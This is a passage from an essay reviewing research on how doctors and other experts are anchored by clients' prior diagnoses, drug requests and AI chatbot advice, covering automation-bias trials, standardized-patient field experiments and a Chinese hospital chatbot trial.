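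The interns did consider fewer alternative diagnoses when a letter included a suggestion. They later listed an average of 1.85 alternatives for letters without a suggestion and 1.42 for letters with a wrong one. Correct suggestions shortened the list almost as much. A short list does no harm if the first diagnosis is right, but if the patient doesn't improve, the doctor has fewer alternatives to go back to.

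In *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis* (2021), Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues used a simulated patient with a heart attack. They randomly assigned 156 medical students to hear no diagnosis beforehand, the right one, or a wrong one (a blood clot in the lung), and also tested 44 physicians. According to Staal and colleagues, participants who had heard a diagnosis asked fewer questions and worked through the alternatives less systematically, even when the diagnosis was right. Experienced physicians were affected too. Experts detect a client's error mainly by asking questions, so they are less likely to detect a wrong belief if hearing it leads them to ask fewer.

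Early suggestions can also widen a doctor's search, if there are enough of them. In a British trial, 297 GPs diagnosed nine patients on a computer by asking for whatever information they wanted. One group first saw a list of possible diagnoses, 17 on average, that always included the right one. They were correct in 69% of cases, against 63% for GPs who saw no list. Another group had to give a diagnosis before seeing any suggestions and was correct in 65% of cases, which was not significantly better than with no list. Kostopoulou and colleagues then found that the early list also improved accuracy among family doctors in Greece (*Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of family physicians*, 2015).

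Doctors form their first hypotheses within seconds and choose their questions based on them. A list of possible diseases given at that moment can add one the doctor would not have thought of. A client could do the same by asking "Could it be any of these?", but a client who brings one firm diagnosis gives much less of this help.

Later online experiments with British family doctors were designed to find the mechanism, but showed no clear, consistent effect of the lists on how the doctors reasoned. They did point to a possible hazard, because doctors whose own first guess appeared on the list tended to ask for less information, interpret it as support for their guess, and become more certain. When a patient's chatbot suggests the doctor's own first guess, the doctor may likewise stop looking too soon, and will probably feel that two independent opinions agree.

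### A line in the triage note

All of these doctors knew they were taking part in a study. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for anchoring bias during physician decision-making*, looked for the same effect in the records of real emergency visits. The patients had congestive heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly, and came to the emergency department short of breath. Heart failure often causes breathlessness, but so does a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in the lung. Before a doctor sees the patient, staff write the reason for the visit in a triage note. Some notes mentioned only breathlessness, and others mentioned heart failure.

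Doctors tested for a clot in the lungs less often, or later, when the patient's note mentioned heart failure. *Bias may affect testing for pulmonary embolism*, a trade-press summary of the study, reports that testing fell by one-third. The study included 108,019 patients, according to JUCM, a journal of urgent care.

Every patient in the study had heart failure, so the note added nothing to the medical history. It only meant that the doctor saw one explanation first. A lower risk of clots does not seem to explain the difference in testing, because both groups turned out to have pulmonary embolisms at the same rate over the next 30 days.

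The evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomised trial. JournalFeed, which reviews research for emergency doctors, points out that 25.5% of patients in one group had previously been in hospital with a flare-up of heart failure, compared with 43.6% in the other. The triage staff probably had reasons for naming heart failure in some notes and not in others, and the doctors may have seen the same reasons. Some of the tests the researchers counted are also used for purposes other than finding a clot.

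The note also differed from a chatbot's wrong diagnosis in that the patients did have heart failure, which must often have caused their breathlessness. The danger came from the test that the doctor then didn't order. A seeded belief could be true and still mislead in the same way, as when a patient with a known bad back tells the doctor that it is hurting again.

In UCLA Health's *"Anchoring bias" can delay testing and diagnosis by physicians for deadly conditions*, Ly advises doctors to keep an open mind and their colleagues to avoid anchoring them when passing on information. A hospital can train its triage nurses to write only the symptom, such as "shortness of breath", but it can hardly ask patients not to share their theories, and it would lose useful information if they complied.

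### When the suggestion comes from a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. Researchers developed the idea in the 1990s while studying automated cockpits, where pilots had other instruments that could have exposed the automation's mistakes. Psychologists distinguish two forms. In an error of commission, the person acts on a wrong output, for instance by shutting down a healthy engine after a false fire warning. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

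*Can Physician Judgment Enhance Model Trustworthiness?* (2023) cites research in which even experienced radiologists were prone to automation bias when an AI system helped them read mammograms.

A doctor can make either error when a patient brings a chatbot's explanation. In the numb leg example from the first section, treating the disc would be an error of commission, and failing to examine the knee because the chatbot didn't mention it would be an error of omission. Recent trials have mostly measured errors of commission, because researchers can give people a wrong answer and count how many accept it.

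### Wrong advice about skin disease

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared 623 members of the public with 153 primary care physicians. Orson Xu of Columbia University led the trial, and *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026. Each lay participant judged 12 photographs of moles as harmless or cancerous, with and without an AI system that was right about ten and wrong about two. Some participants saw only the system's answer and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map, a set of similar pictures, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images.

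With AI, the public's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. People who read prose explanations gained 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and lost 21.1 when it was wrong. Those who saw only the bare answer gained 8.6 points and lost 14.6. By these figures, the AI could be wrong about 39% of the time with the prose explanation, and 37% with the bare answer, before it stopped helping. So the explanation hardly improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad, and mainly led them to follow both more.

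This part of the trial shows how clients may form their beliefs. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, makes the same connection.

The physicians had a harder task. They saw 12 photographs of skin conditions, including eczema, Lyme disease and a rare skin lymphoma, and typed in up to three diagnoses for each. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever type of explanation came with it. Zewe's MIT article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes this as clinicians catching the AI's errors.

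The physicians' unaided scores make that reading doubtful. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, so wrong advice could have lowered their accuracy by at most about 11.5 percentage points, even if they had all followed it. A physician who would have been wrong anyway, and is still wrong after bad advice, has not caught the AI's error. If the physicians were about as accurate on the cases that misled the AI as on the rest, they caught roughly one in ten of its errors. They had only a photograph to work from, with no history, examination or patient age, so their low scores do not mean that they were bad doctors.

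The physicians were also slow to adopt good advice. With AI, their first diagnosis was right in about 33% of cases, although the AI was right in 79%. The correct diagnosis was among the three they listed in about 60% of cases with AI, compared with 16% without it. This pattern looks more like caution about all advice than skill at spotting bad advice.

Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students to test whether experience protects against wrong advice. They classed participants who were right only when the AI was right as deferential, and found more of them among the students than among the physicians. Columbia DBMI presents this as evidence that resistance to bad advice grows with years of practice.

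But the measure doesn't separate deference from lack of skill. A doctor who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would get two AI-error cases in a row wrong 78% of the time (0.885 × 0.885), and would then usually count as deferential. Weaker diagnosticians are more likely to be misclassified this way, so part of the difference between students and physicians comes from the definition. The same problem affects another widely reported result of the trial, that the most deferential people were the worst at the task to begin with. That may well be true, but the measure would tend to produce this result even if it weren't.

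### Who gives the first opinion

A client who consults AI first does so before the expert has formed a view, so the order of the two judgements could matter. Xu and colleagues had half of their participants decide before seeing the AI's suggestion and half afterwards. Everyone then made a second decision, by which point both halves had received the same information. The order made no difference to the overall accuracy of these second decisions among either the physicians or the public.

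Order may have affected who deferred. Among physicians who read prose explanations, the share counted as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI went first. Xu calls this effect particularly strong in Columbia DBMI's article, but the trial divided 153 physicians among eight conditions, or about 19 in each, so a 19-point gap amounts to roughly four people. Among the public, the increase averaged 8.4 points and was not statistically significant.

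Another trial that varied the order found a small advantage for consulting the AI first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. The researchers had instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the physician's, and list where the two agreed and disagreed. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own answers. The other answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, then consulted the AI and could revise their answers.

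Physicians who saw the AI's output before answering scored 85%. Those who saw it only after giving an initial answer scored 82%, up from 75% on their initial answers. The 3-point difference between the groups could be chance, because the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. The group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, and that difference is less likely to be chance. Years of experience made no difference to the scores.

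The trial shows how often an AI's advice makes a doctor's decision worse, but not how often doctors catch the AI's errors, because the researchers planted none. In the group that answered first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physicians consulted the AI and fell in 12, so about one in five changes was for the worse. Most of those drops were one point out of four. The AI alone averaged 87%, about the same as the physicians who had its help.

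People who want to reduce anchoring often recommend that experts commit to a judgment before hearing the AI's view. Xu and colleagues recommend this for clinicians, and Zewe describes a version in which the AI then suggests other conditions to consider. In the previous section's terms, this should raise the catch rate but may also lower r, the accuracy of experts whose clients are right. The British GPs who committed first gained almost nothing from then seeing a list of alternatives, while those who saw the list first improved. Committing first therefore makes most sense where the AI is often wrong, or where the expert is the last person who could notice an error.

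Everett and colleagues also compared the AI's analysis with the physician's in 58 of the trial's cases. When the AI went first, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 3% of cases. When the physician went first and pasted their answers into the conversation, the figure was 48%. The instructions told the AI to disregard the physician's opinion and form its own, but it sometimes failed to do so.

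If a doctor who wants a second opinion on a client's belief types "The patient thinks it is a slipped disc" into another chatbot, that sentence may bias the answer towards a slipped disc. A doctor who enters only the symptoms and findings, without anyone's theories, will probably get a more independent answer.

### Reminders and warnings

Hospitals could try to reduce automation bias with nudges, which are small changes to what the expert sees at the moment of decision. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) tested reminders about responsibility on 96 Chinese physicians. The physicians diagnosed ten cases from the national licensing exam, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasoning, and could revise their answer if the two differed. The researchers told one group that the physician was fully responsible for the result,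 and another that the physician and the AI developer shared responsibility equally. A third group saw cues about responsibility when their diagnosis differed from the AI's, and a control group saw no messages about responsibility.

Physicians told that they were fully responsible were right in 59.6% of cases, about the same as the control group's 59.2%. The group that saw cues at the point of disagreement was right in 71.7%. The group with shared responsibility was right in 49.6%, though that drop could be chance. A general warning at the start of a shift may therefore help less than a short prompt shown with the case where it matters.

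It is less clear whether the prompts helped physicians resist bad advice. Liu and Wu planted no errors, and a model like GPT-5.2 probably answers most licensing-exam questions correctly, so a prompt that only made physicians follow the AI more often would also have raised their scores. Physicians who saw the prompts changed their answers more than the control group did. But so did physicians in the shared-responsibility group, whose accuracy did not improve and may have fallen, which suggests that the prompts helped physicians judge when to switch. With 24 physicians in each group, this is still a hypothesis, worth testing on cases where the AI is deliberately wrong.

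Software can detect that its own suggestion conflicts with the doctor's diagnosis and show a message. No such message appears when a patient's belief came from an AI on their own phone, so the doctor has to notice the conflict without help.

### Experts who trust AI too little

Experts can also rely too little on machines, the opposite of automation bias. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, found this among 372 Danish primary care physicians. The researchers described patients who might have a urinary tract infection and asked each physician how likely an infection was. Then they revealed a test result and asked again. Some physicians learned that the result came from a urine dipstick, which they use all the time, and others that it came from an AI tool. Both tests detected 80% of infections and correctly cleared 60% of patients who had none.

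The physicians changed their estimates 41% less when the result came from AI. About a third ignored the AI almost completely. Those who ignored it practised and prescribed much like the others, though their clinics used less technology. Many said they did not understand how the tool worked.

The physicians also misjudged how informative the AI's results were. With a test of this accuracy, a negative result is stronger evidence than a positive one. If a patient has a 50% chance of infection, a positive result should raise it by 17 points, to 67%, and a negative result should lower it by 25 points, to 25%. The physicians accounted for this difference when the result came from a dipstick. When it came from AI, they treated positive and negative results as equally informative and gave too little weight to the negative ones, so they prescribed more antibiotics after a negative AI result than after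 a negative dipstick.

American physicians have also passed up good advice. Everett and colleagues describe an earlier trial with the same cases, in which physicians who could use an ordinary chatbot did not score significantly better than physicians without one. The chatbot alone had a median score of 92%. Whether an expert trusts AI too much or too little therefore seems to depend on how the advice is presented. The Danish physicians received a bare result from an unfamiliar tool, while the version of GPT-4 that raised scores gave reasons and responded to the physician's own. A client who has read 15 pages of explanation is more likely to pass on something like those reasons than a bare result.

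### Teachers and lawyers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from medicine. Few experiments show teachers an AI's mark before they grade or give lawyers an AI's analysis with a planted error, and there seems to be no reliable estimate of how often either profession catches the AI's errors. Anchoring is a general feature of human judgement, so it probably affects teachers and lawyers too, but the size of the effect could be quite different.

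Such an experiment would be harder to score with essays than with X-rays. Researchers can't say that a teacher failed to correct an AI's mark unless they know the right one, and experienced teachers often disagree by a grade or more. Researchers could have a panel mark each essay without seeing the AI's mark, then shift the AI's mark up or down at random and measure how far other teachers' marks move with it. This would show the suggestion's influence without requiring a single correct mark, and it would resemble what happens when a parent arrives with a chatbot's opinion that an essay deserved an A.

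Errors in legal research can be clearer than errors in medical diagnosis, because a cited case either exists or does not. A lawyer can look it up in a few minutes, so if few lawyers caught a made-up case, that would suggest a failure to check more than a lack of knowledge. An AI's opinion that a claim is strong is more like a diagnosis, because a lawyer can test it only by judgement.

### From a tool to a client

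The anchoring in these experiments probably also occurs when a client brings an AI's suggestion to an expert, because it does not depend on who makes the suggestion. Clients also tend to speak first. Doctors usually begin by asking what the problem is, and a patient who answers "ChatGPT thinks it's a disc" gives the doctor the AI's opinion before the doctor has formed one. Doctors can partly avoid this by asking about the symptoms before asking for the patient's own ideas.

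Physicians in the Danish experiment counted the same evidence twice, a mistake that may be even easier to make with a client. Huang and colleagues told some physicians that the AI had already taken the dipstick result into account, so seeing the dipstick as well added nothing. These physicians still treated the two results as separate evidence, and prescribed more often when both were positive than when they saw only the positive AI result. Similarly, a patient's chatbot usually bases its answer on what the patient typed. If the patient then describes the same symptoms to the doctor, the description and the chatbot's diagnosis are largely one piece of evidence, and a doctor who counts them as two will be too confident.

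The cases in these experiments were also complete and the same for everyone. A belief picked up from an AI can affect which symptoms a real client mentions, so the rate at which experts catch errors in a clinic could be lower than the Dutch residents' 59%.

Other differences could raise the catch rate. The Danish physicians were told to assume that the AI tool was clinically approved, and they still discounted its advice. A doctor has less reason to trust an unnamed chatbot that a patient consulted, and may examine its claims more critically than those of a hospital's own software. Some doctors may go too far and dismiss a correct diagnosis because it came from a chatbot.

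The patient's presence may also have the opposite effect. A patient whose suggestion is rejected can look disappointed, file a complaint or find another doctor. A physician who rejects a suggestion on a screen faces none of these reactions, so these experiments can measure deference but reveal little about accommodation, such as ordering a scan the physician does not believe in. To measure how often that happens, researchers need someone to ask for the scan in person, and some have sent actors into real clinics to do so.

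## Field experiments with actors posing as clients

Researchers can study how a doctor handles a patient's request by sending an actor to make it. The earlier comparison of doctors and chatbots in Henan used these actors, called standardized patients, to measure accuracy. Researchers can also use them to test the effect of changing what a client says.

Researchers first write a case whose right answer they know. They train several actors to present it in the same way and to give the same answers to likely questions about sleep, pain or past illnesses. Then they decide at random what each actor will add. For example, one names a drug while another says nothing about treatment. The doctor believes the actor is an ordinary patient, and after the visit the actor writes down what the doctor did. Some teams also check a hidden recording, the prescription and the medical notes.

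Hospital records don't allow such a clean comparison, because patients who ask for a drug may be sicker or better informed than those who don't. Studies in which doctors respond to written cases avoid that problem, but they leave out the pressure of having a patient in the room.

Actors can describe chest pain but cannot produce an abnormal blood test, so researchers mostly choose conditions that doctors diagnose by asking questions. Actors also usually visit a doctor only once, so the doctor has no long relationship to protect. Chen and colleagues avoided both problems by giving a chatbot to real patients, but nobody knew those patients' correct diagnoses in advance.

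The method suits medicine better than law or teaching. An actor could bring a solicitor a hopeless claim drafted by a chatbot, but the fees would add up quickly. Teachers see their pupils every day, so an actor could hardly pose as a pupil's parent. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on clients who consult AI first in either profession.

### Asking for an antidepressant

The best-known experiment on patients' requests took place in 2003 and 2004, when American drug companies were advertising antidepressants on television. For *Influence of patients' requests for direct-to-consumer advertised antidepressants* (2005), Kravitz, Epstein and colleagues sent actors on 298 visits to 152 family doctors and general internists in Sacramento, San Francisco and Rochester, New York. The doctors had agreed to take part but did not know when an actor would come. In 13% of visits, they suspected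 that the patient was an actor.

Each actor portrayed either major depression or adjustment disorder, a temporary low mood brought on by events. Antidepressants are a standard treatment for major depression, but the case for treating adjustment disorder with a drug is much weaker. The actors asked for a particular brand in about a third of the visits, asked about medicine without naming a brand in another third, and made no request in the rest.

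| What the actor asked for | Antidepressant prescribed for major depression | Antidepressant prescribed for adjustment disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 10% |
| Medicine in general | 76% | 39% |
| A named brand | 53% | 55% |

Requests therefore raised prescribing both where it was likely to help and where it probably wasn't needed. When the actor named a brand, the doctors were no more likely to prescribe for major depression than for adjustment disorder. When the actor asked about medicine in general, they prescribed more often for major depression, by a gap of 37 percentage points. The gap was 21 points when the actor asked for nothing. Each figure in the table comes from only about 50 visits, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference between the gaps for general and brand requests.

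A request for an antidepressant resembles a seeded belief that is roughly right for a patient with major depression and wrong for one with adjustment disorder. Among patients with adjustment disorder, the doctors withheld the drug from 90% of those who didn't ask for it, 61% of those who made a general request, and 45% of those who asked for a brand.

The break-even calculation from the worked example also applies here. Brand requests raised the prescribing rate by 22 percentage points for major depression and 45 points for adjustment disorder. If an unnecessary prescription does as much harm as a missing one, brand requests make prescribing worse once more than about a third of the people who make them have adjustment disorder, the milder condition. For general requests, the threshold is about 61%. The calculation assumes that every patient with major depression should get a drug, but some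 do well with therapy alone.

Kravitz and colleagues also used a broader measure of care for major depression. They counted a doctor's first response as minimally acceptable if it included an antidepressant, a referral to a mental health professional, or a follow-up appointment within two weeks. Only 56% of the actors who asked for nothing received such care, compared with 90% of those who named a brand and 98% of those who asked about medicine in general. By this standard, a ban on requests would have left many patients who asked without minimally acceptable care.

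The wording of a request may affect how much a doctor investigates. In a later analysis of the same visits, reported in *Patients' requests for antidepressants can influence physician evaluation of depression* (deGier, 2006), doctors evaluated depression more thoroughly after a general request than after a brand request or no request. General requests also made doctors more likely to ask about suicidal thoughts or acts. When a patient asks whether medicine might help, the doctor has to find out what is wrong before answering, whereas a request for a brand moves the conversation on to whether to prescribe it.

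Asking for medication affected diagnoses as well as prescriptions. According to NIMH, the US National Institute of Mental Health, doctors recorded a mental health diagnosis for 88% of the actors portraying major depression who asked for medication, and for 65% of those who did not. For actors portraying adjustment disorder, the figures were 50% and 18%. The requests presumably made some doctors more confident that the patient was ill, which would be deference when the diagnosis was wrong. But a doctor who prescribes to please a patient must also record a diagnosis to justify the prescription, so accommodation could produce the same numbers.

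Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer guide to drug safety, reports that the requested brand was Paxil. Among the actors portraying adjustment disorder who asked for Paxil and were prescribed an antidepressant, about two-thirds received Paxil and the rest received a different drug. No actor portraying the disorder received Paxil without asking for it. Some doctors therefore agreed to prescribe an antidepressant but chose the drug themselves. A record of whether patients got the exact drug they requested would have missed this.

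### Naming a painkiller

McKinlay, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2014) tested patients' requests for drugs with actors on film instead of in the clinic. They showed 192 primary care physicians in six American states a patient with symptoms of sciatica (pain running from the back down the leg) and another with knee arthritis. In half of the sciatica films the patient asked for oxycodone, a strong opioid, and in half of the arthritis films for Celebrex, a brand-name anti-inflammatory. The other patients asked only for something to help with the pain.

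Of the doctors who saw the request for oxycodone, 19.8% said they would prescribe it, compared with 1% of those who saw the general request. For Celebrex, the figures were 53% and 24%. Neither drug was a good choice. Medical Xpress' *Patient requests for specific drugs have major impact on prescribing* (2014) explains that doctors generally do not recommend strong opioids for sciatica, especially in new cases, and that Celebrex cost much more than similar drugs but worked no better.

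The requests mainly affected which drug the patients got. Patients who asked for oxycodone were more likely to be offered a strong opioid and less likely a weak one. Those who asked for Celebrex were much less likely to be offered an ordinary anti-inflammatory. In a second paper on the sciatica films, *Physician assessments of drug seeking behavior*, Fischer, McKinlay and colleagues (2017) report that 66% of doctors would have prescribed some opioid after the specific request and 55% after the general one. The difference could be due to chance.

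The doctors knew they were watching a film, so the experiment is weaker evidence than a covert visit of how they behave under pressure. But the researchers could interview them straight afterwards, which is difficult after a covert visit.

The patient in the film claimed to have taken a spouse's leftover oxycodone the night before and found that it worked. Many doctors noticed this possible warning sign. When asked for possible diagnoses, 21% of those who saw the request listed drug-seeking, meaning an attempt to get a drug without a medical need for it, compared with 3% of the others. Yet the doctors who listed it were about as likely as the rest to prescribe some opioid (61% against 60%). Only 23 doctors listed it, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

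The interviews help explain why suspicion had so little effect. The team recorded interviews with 95 doctors about the oxycodone request, and 52 of them brought up drug-seeking. Only two of the 52 concluded that it was the most likely explanation, and neither prescribed an opioid. The other 50 were unsure or decided that the patient was probably honest. One said, "Perhaps I'm gullible, but I believed his story." Those who believed the patient most often did so because the symptoms, the manner and sometimes the job fitted together.

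Checking whether a patient's story is consistent is a poor way to detect a chatbot's error. The chatbot's explanation usually fits the symptoms because the patient typed them in, and a patient who believes a wrong explanation can repeat it without any sign of lying.

Some doctors would have compromised by giving a few days' supply, about 12 pills in one case, and using the time to examine the patient and order a scan. This limited accommodation keeps open the chance of finding a mistake.

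McKinlay and colleagues found no sign that a doctor's experience affected their willingness to grant a request, although half of the doctors had more than 20 years in practice. Columbia DBMI inferred from the dermatology trial that doctors with more years in practice are more resistant to bad advice, and this finding offers little support for that idea. However, recognising a skin disease and refusing a patient's request may be different skills.

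### Showing knowledge of antibiotics

Informed clients can also protect themselves against unnecessary treatment. Doctors in China were prescribing antibiotics far too often, and antibiotics do nothing against flu because it is viral. In *Patient knowledge and antibiotic abuse*, Currie, Lin and Zhang (2011) sent pairs of actors to the same doctors in China to describe the same flu-like symptoms. One actor in each pair also asked a question that showed an understanding of when antibiotics are appropriate.

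The doctors prescribed fewer antibiotics to the informed patients, and these patients' drugs cost less. The doctors also told them more about possible side effects, but the quality of the interaction suffered. A client who arrives with a correct belief may therefore get better treatment from a less friendly doctor. Researchers who judged these visits only by how pleasant they were would have counted the patient's knowledge as a problem.

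Currie and colleagues concluded that the overuse of antibiotics stems largely from the people who supply them, not from patients' demand. Many doctors in China had a financial incentive to prescribe. A follow-up experiment, *Addressing antibiotic abuse in China*, removed that incentive in some visits to try to separate its effect from the effect of patients' demand. Where experts profit from overtreatment, they may not be a neutral check on clients' mistakes, and a client whose chatbot advises against a drug may be the one correcting the error.

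All these actors made their request or showed their knowledge once, but a real client may insist. *Dispensing Antibiotics without a Prescription for Acute Cough Associated with Common Cold*, a study of pharmacies in Shenyang, China, scripted three levels of demand to allow for this. The simulated client first asked for some medicine for a cough and became more explicit at the next level. Researchers could use the same approach to find out how firmly a client must repeat a chatbot's advice before an expert gives way.

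### A wrong prescription at the optician's

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the closest field experiment to a test of whether experts find mistakes in information that clients bring, which is a slightly different question from whether a doctor will refuse a request for a drug. In *How prior spectacle prescriptions shape diagnostic behavior*, they sent actors to opticians in Shaanxi, a province in western China, for a second opinion on their eyesight. Some actors brought no earlier prescription, some brought a correct one, and some brought a wrong one. The researchers then compared the optometrists' prescriptions with those of an expert ophthalmologist.

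Optometrists who saw an earlier prescription were less accurate, especially when it was wrong. They were also less likely to carry out key tests and spent less time on the examination. Yang and colleagues attribute this to anchoring.

Eyesight suits this kind of test because the actors do not have to fake anything. Two related Chinese studies show how researchers establish each actor's correct prescription. In *Using Incognito Standardised Patients to Evaluate Quality of Eye Care in China* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a senior ophthalmologist examined 52 actors before any of them visited an optician. *Effect of no eyeglasses sales on the quality of eye care* describes the procedure in more detail. A machine measured each eye three times, and the ophthalmologist started from the average and adjusted the lenses according to what the actor could see. The actors, all graduate students from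 the area who spoke the local dialect, then had three days of training.

An optometrist who doubts a client's old prescription can check it by measuring the eye. This makes the result more worrying than a similar one from written cases, where misled participants have no further evidence to collect. The old prescription seems to have made the optometrists less inclined to collect more evidence, much as a suggested diagnosis did in the heart-attack simulation by Meyer and colleagues.

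The optometrists lost the most accuracy when the earlier prescription was wrong, but Yang and colleagues describe the loss as an effect of earlier prescriptions in general. If correct ones also made the optometrists less accurate, the overall effect would be much worse than in the worked example, where correct beliefs helped more than wrong ones harmed. A client would then do better not to show the old prescription, however reliable it was. The Dutch residents, by contrast, did gain from correct suggestions. My guess is that an optometrist who has skipped half the tests has less reason to keep a correct prescription exactly as it is.

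The experiment probably measures deference to the earlier prescription more than accommodation of the customer. A customer who asks for a second opinion is not insisting that the first was right, so an optometrist who changes the prescription risks little offence. Some optometrists may also have copied the old prescription because that is quicker than measuring again. They saw what looked like the work of a fellow professional, which deserves more trust than an unnamed chatbot, so experts could be more willing to correct a client who has consulted AI. But a client who has spent an evening with the chatbot may defend its answer more than a customer would defend an old prescription, which could make correction harder.

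### Putting the AI's suggestion in the client's mouth

Two registered trials use actors posing as clients who have already consulted AI. Neither team appears to have published results by early December 2026, but the designs show which questions the results could settle.

Burtch and colleagues (2026), in *Physician Responses to Patient Use of Generative AI for Self-Diagnosis*, planned to contact between 288 and 960 physicians through online consultations from November 2025. The patient's first message reports a diagnosis from AI in one group, a suggestion from a friend of a friend in another, and no suggestion in the control group. The profiles are otherwise the same. After the first message, a generative AI system plays the patient and answers the physician's questions.

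The friend-of-a-friend group helps show whether doctors change their behaviour in response to AI or to any suggestion. If both suggestions affect the doctors equally, the older research on anchoring probably applies to chatbots with little change. A stronger response to the AI diagnosis would mean that doctors give it some authority of its own, even when they hear it second-hand. A weaker response would match that of the Danish physicians, who discounted a test result when it came from an AI tool.

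The researchers will compare the doctors' diagnoses and recommendations with the correct ones, counting a referral to an in-person visit as correct when the case requires it. They will also measure response times and any hesitation or delay in agreeing to help. A doctor might give good advice to a client who consulted AI first but take longer to accept the request, and accuracy figures would not show that delay.

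The public registration does not specify whether the suggested diagnosis is right or wrong. If it is right, doctors could make better decisions simply by repeating it. The trial can measure how often doctors catch errors only if the suggestion is wrong. If about half the doctors would be right without a suggestion, a trial with 96 doctors in each group could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. With 320 in each group, it could detect differences of about 11 points or more.

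Using AI to play the patient makes a trial of this size affordable and keeps the script's main facts intact. But the AI's messages may be more patient, articulate or consistent than those of a worried person typing on a phone. Online doctors also cannot physically examine anyone, so the trial tests whether they detect an error by asking questions.

In *The Impact of AI on Professional Decision-Making*, Miao and Wang (2025) planned 500 visits by human actors to ordinary hospital clinics in 2026, with scripts for common conditions such as osteoporosis, high blood pressure and prediabetes. The actor presents the AI's advice before the doctor's initial consultation in 200 visits, presents it afterwards in another 200, and does not mention AI in the remaining 100. Miao and Wang also randomly vary whether the advice is high-quality or controversial.

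The main outcome in these experiments is how closely the doctor's plan agrees with the AI's recommendation. Agreement alone doesn't show that the AI influenced the doctor, because a good doctor will often agree with good advice without having heard it. The doctors who hear nothing about AI provide a baseline if the researchers compare their plans with the same recommendations. With that baseline, the possible results are fairly easy to interpret.

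| Agreement with good advice, compared with the baseline | Agreement with controversial advice, compared with the baseline | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | About the same | Doctors use the good advice and screen out the rest |
| Higher | Higher | Doctors follow the client's AI whatever its quality |
| About the same | About the same | Doctors ignore the advice |
| Lower | Lower | Doctors resist advice because it comes from AI |

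Varying when the actor mentions the advice could help separate deference from accommodation. If controversial advice changes doctors' decisions only when they hear it at the start, anchoring is the likely cause. If it changes their decisions just as much after they have formed their own view, they may have found the advice persuasive, or they may have kept their opinion and given the patient what the patient wanted.

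"Controversial" advice can still be correct, so a doctor who follows it has not necessarily made a mistake. If the researchers split the advice evenly, each combination of order and quality will have only about 100 visits, enough to detect large effects but not modest ones.

Neither registration mentions asking the doctors afterwards what they believed. Fischer and colleagues could ask because their doctors knew they had watched an actor. In a covert trial, the researchers would have to reveal the deception first, and a doctor who has just learned that the patient was an actor, or a piece of software, may not be fully candid about why the patient got the scan.

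## A hospital trial that gave real patients a chatbot

Chen and colleagues worked with real patients instead of actors. In June 2025 they offered a chatbot to thousands of people who had booked appointments at a large public hospital in Sichuan, in south-western China, then used the hospital's records to see what the doctors prescribed and which tests they ordered. They published the results in July 2026.

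The hospital has more than 200 outpatient doctors, who handle about 900 visits a day. Its patients are mostly rural. Those in the trial were 45 years old on average, and 44% were farmers. Few were likely to be using AI already, which made the comparison cleaner.

The researchers first randomly assigned the 179 doctors, 117 to an exposed group and 62 to an unexposed group. They then randomly chose which patients booking online with an exposed doctor received a link to the chatbot. Nobody who booked with an unexposed doctor received one. The researchers could measure the effect of offering the chatbot by comparing patients of the same doctor with and without a link. They could also compare patients without a link across the two groups of doctors, to see whether meeting patients who had used the chatbot first changed how doctors treated everyone else. The doctors did not know that an experiment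 was under way.

The main comparison covers 11,666 completed visits to exposed doctors, 5,828 with a link and 5,838 without. Patients usually received the link about a day before the appointment, and it expired after the visit. They used the chatbot before 998 visits, or 17.1% of those with a link. Younger, male and employed patients were more likely to use it.

### What the chatbot told patients

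Most conversations (81.5%) consisted of one message and one reply. Two-thirds of the messages described symptoms and asked what was wrong. The researchers searched the replies for mentions of tests and medicines, then had GPT-4o judge whether each reply recommended them and whether it added a caution.

| Subject | Replies that raised it | Recommended without caution | Any caution |
|---|---|---|---|
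| Diagnostic tests | 58.2% | 94.5% | 3.3% |
| Medicines, other than those below | 58.9% | 19.1% | 69.7% |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 11.0% | 3.8% | 90.8% |
| Antibiotics | 18.2% | 7.8% | 87.6% |

The last two columns give percentages of the replies that raised the subject. The chatbot usually brought these subjects up itself. Patients mentioned tests in only 8.5% of their messages, so a patient who came to the consultation hoping for a scan had probably got the idea from the chatbot.

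The 94.5% figure somewhat overstates how readily the chatbot recommended tests, because conditional advice also counted as a recommendation without caution. One such reply told a patient with a fever to go to hospital for a blood count if the fever lasted beyond the third day. For medicines, even a remark that a drug was not needed counted as a caution. Medicines also call for more warnings than tests, because patients can take leftover antibiotics at home but have to go elsewhere for a CT scan.

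To find out whether their chatbot was unusual, the researchers sent 957 opening messages to six other models, two from OpenAI (GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.5) and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek. All six recommended tests without caution in 92% to 99% of mentions, and medicines in 10% to 56%. The hospital's chatbot most resembled GPT-5.5. GPT-4o recommended medicines without caution more than half the time, partly because phrases such as "the doctor may prescribe" counted as recommendations. When the researchers repeated the procedure on 100 messages, roughly one classification in ten changed, so small differences between models mean little.

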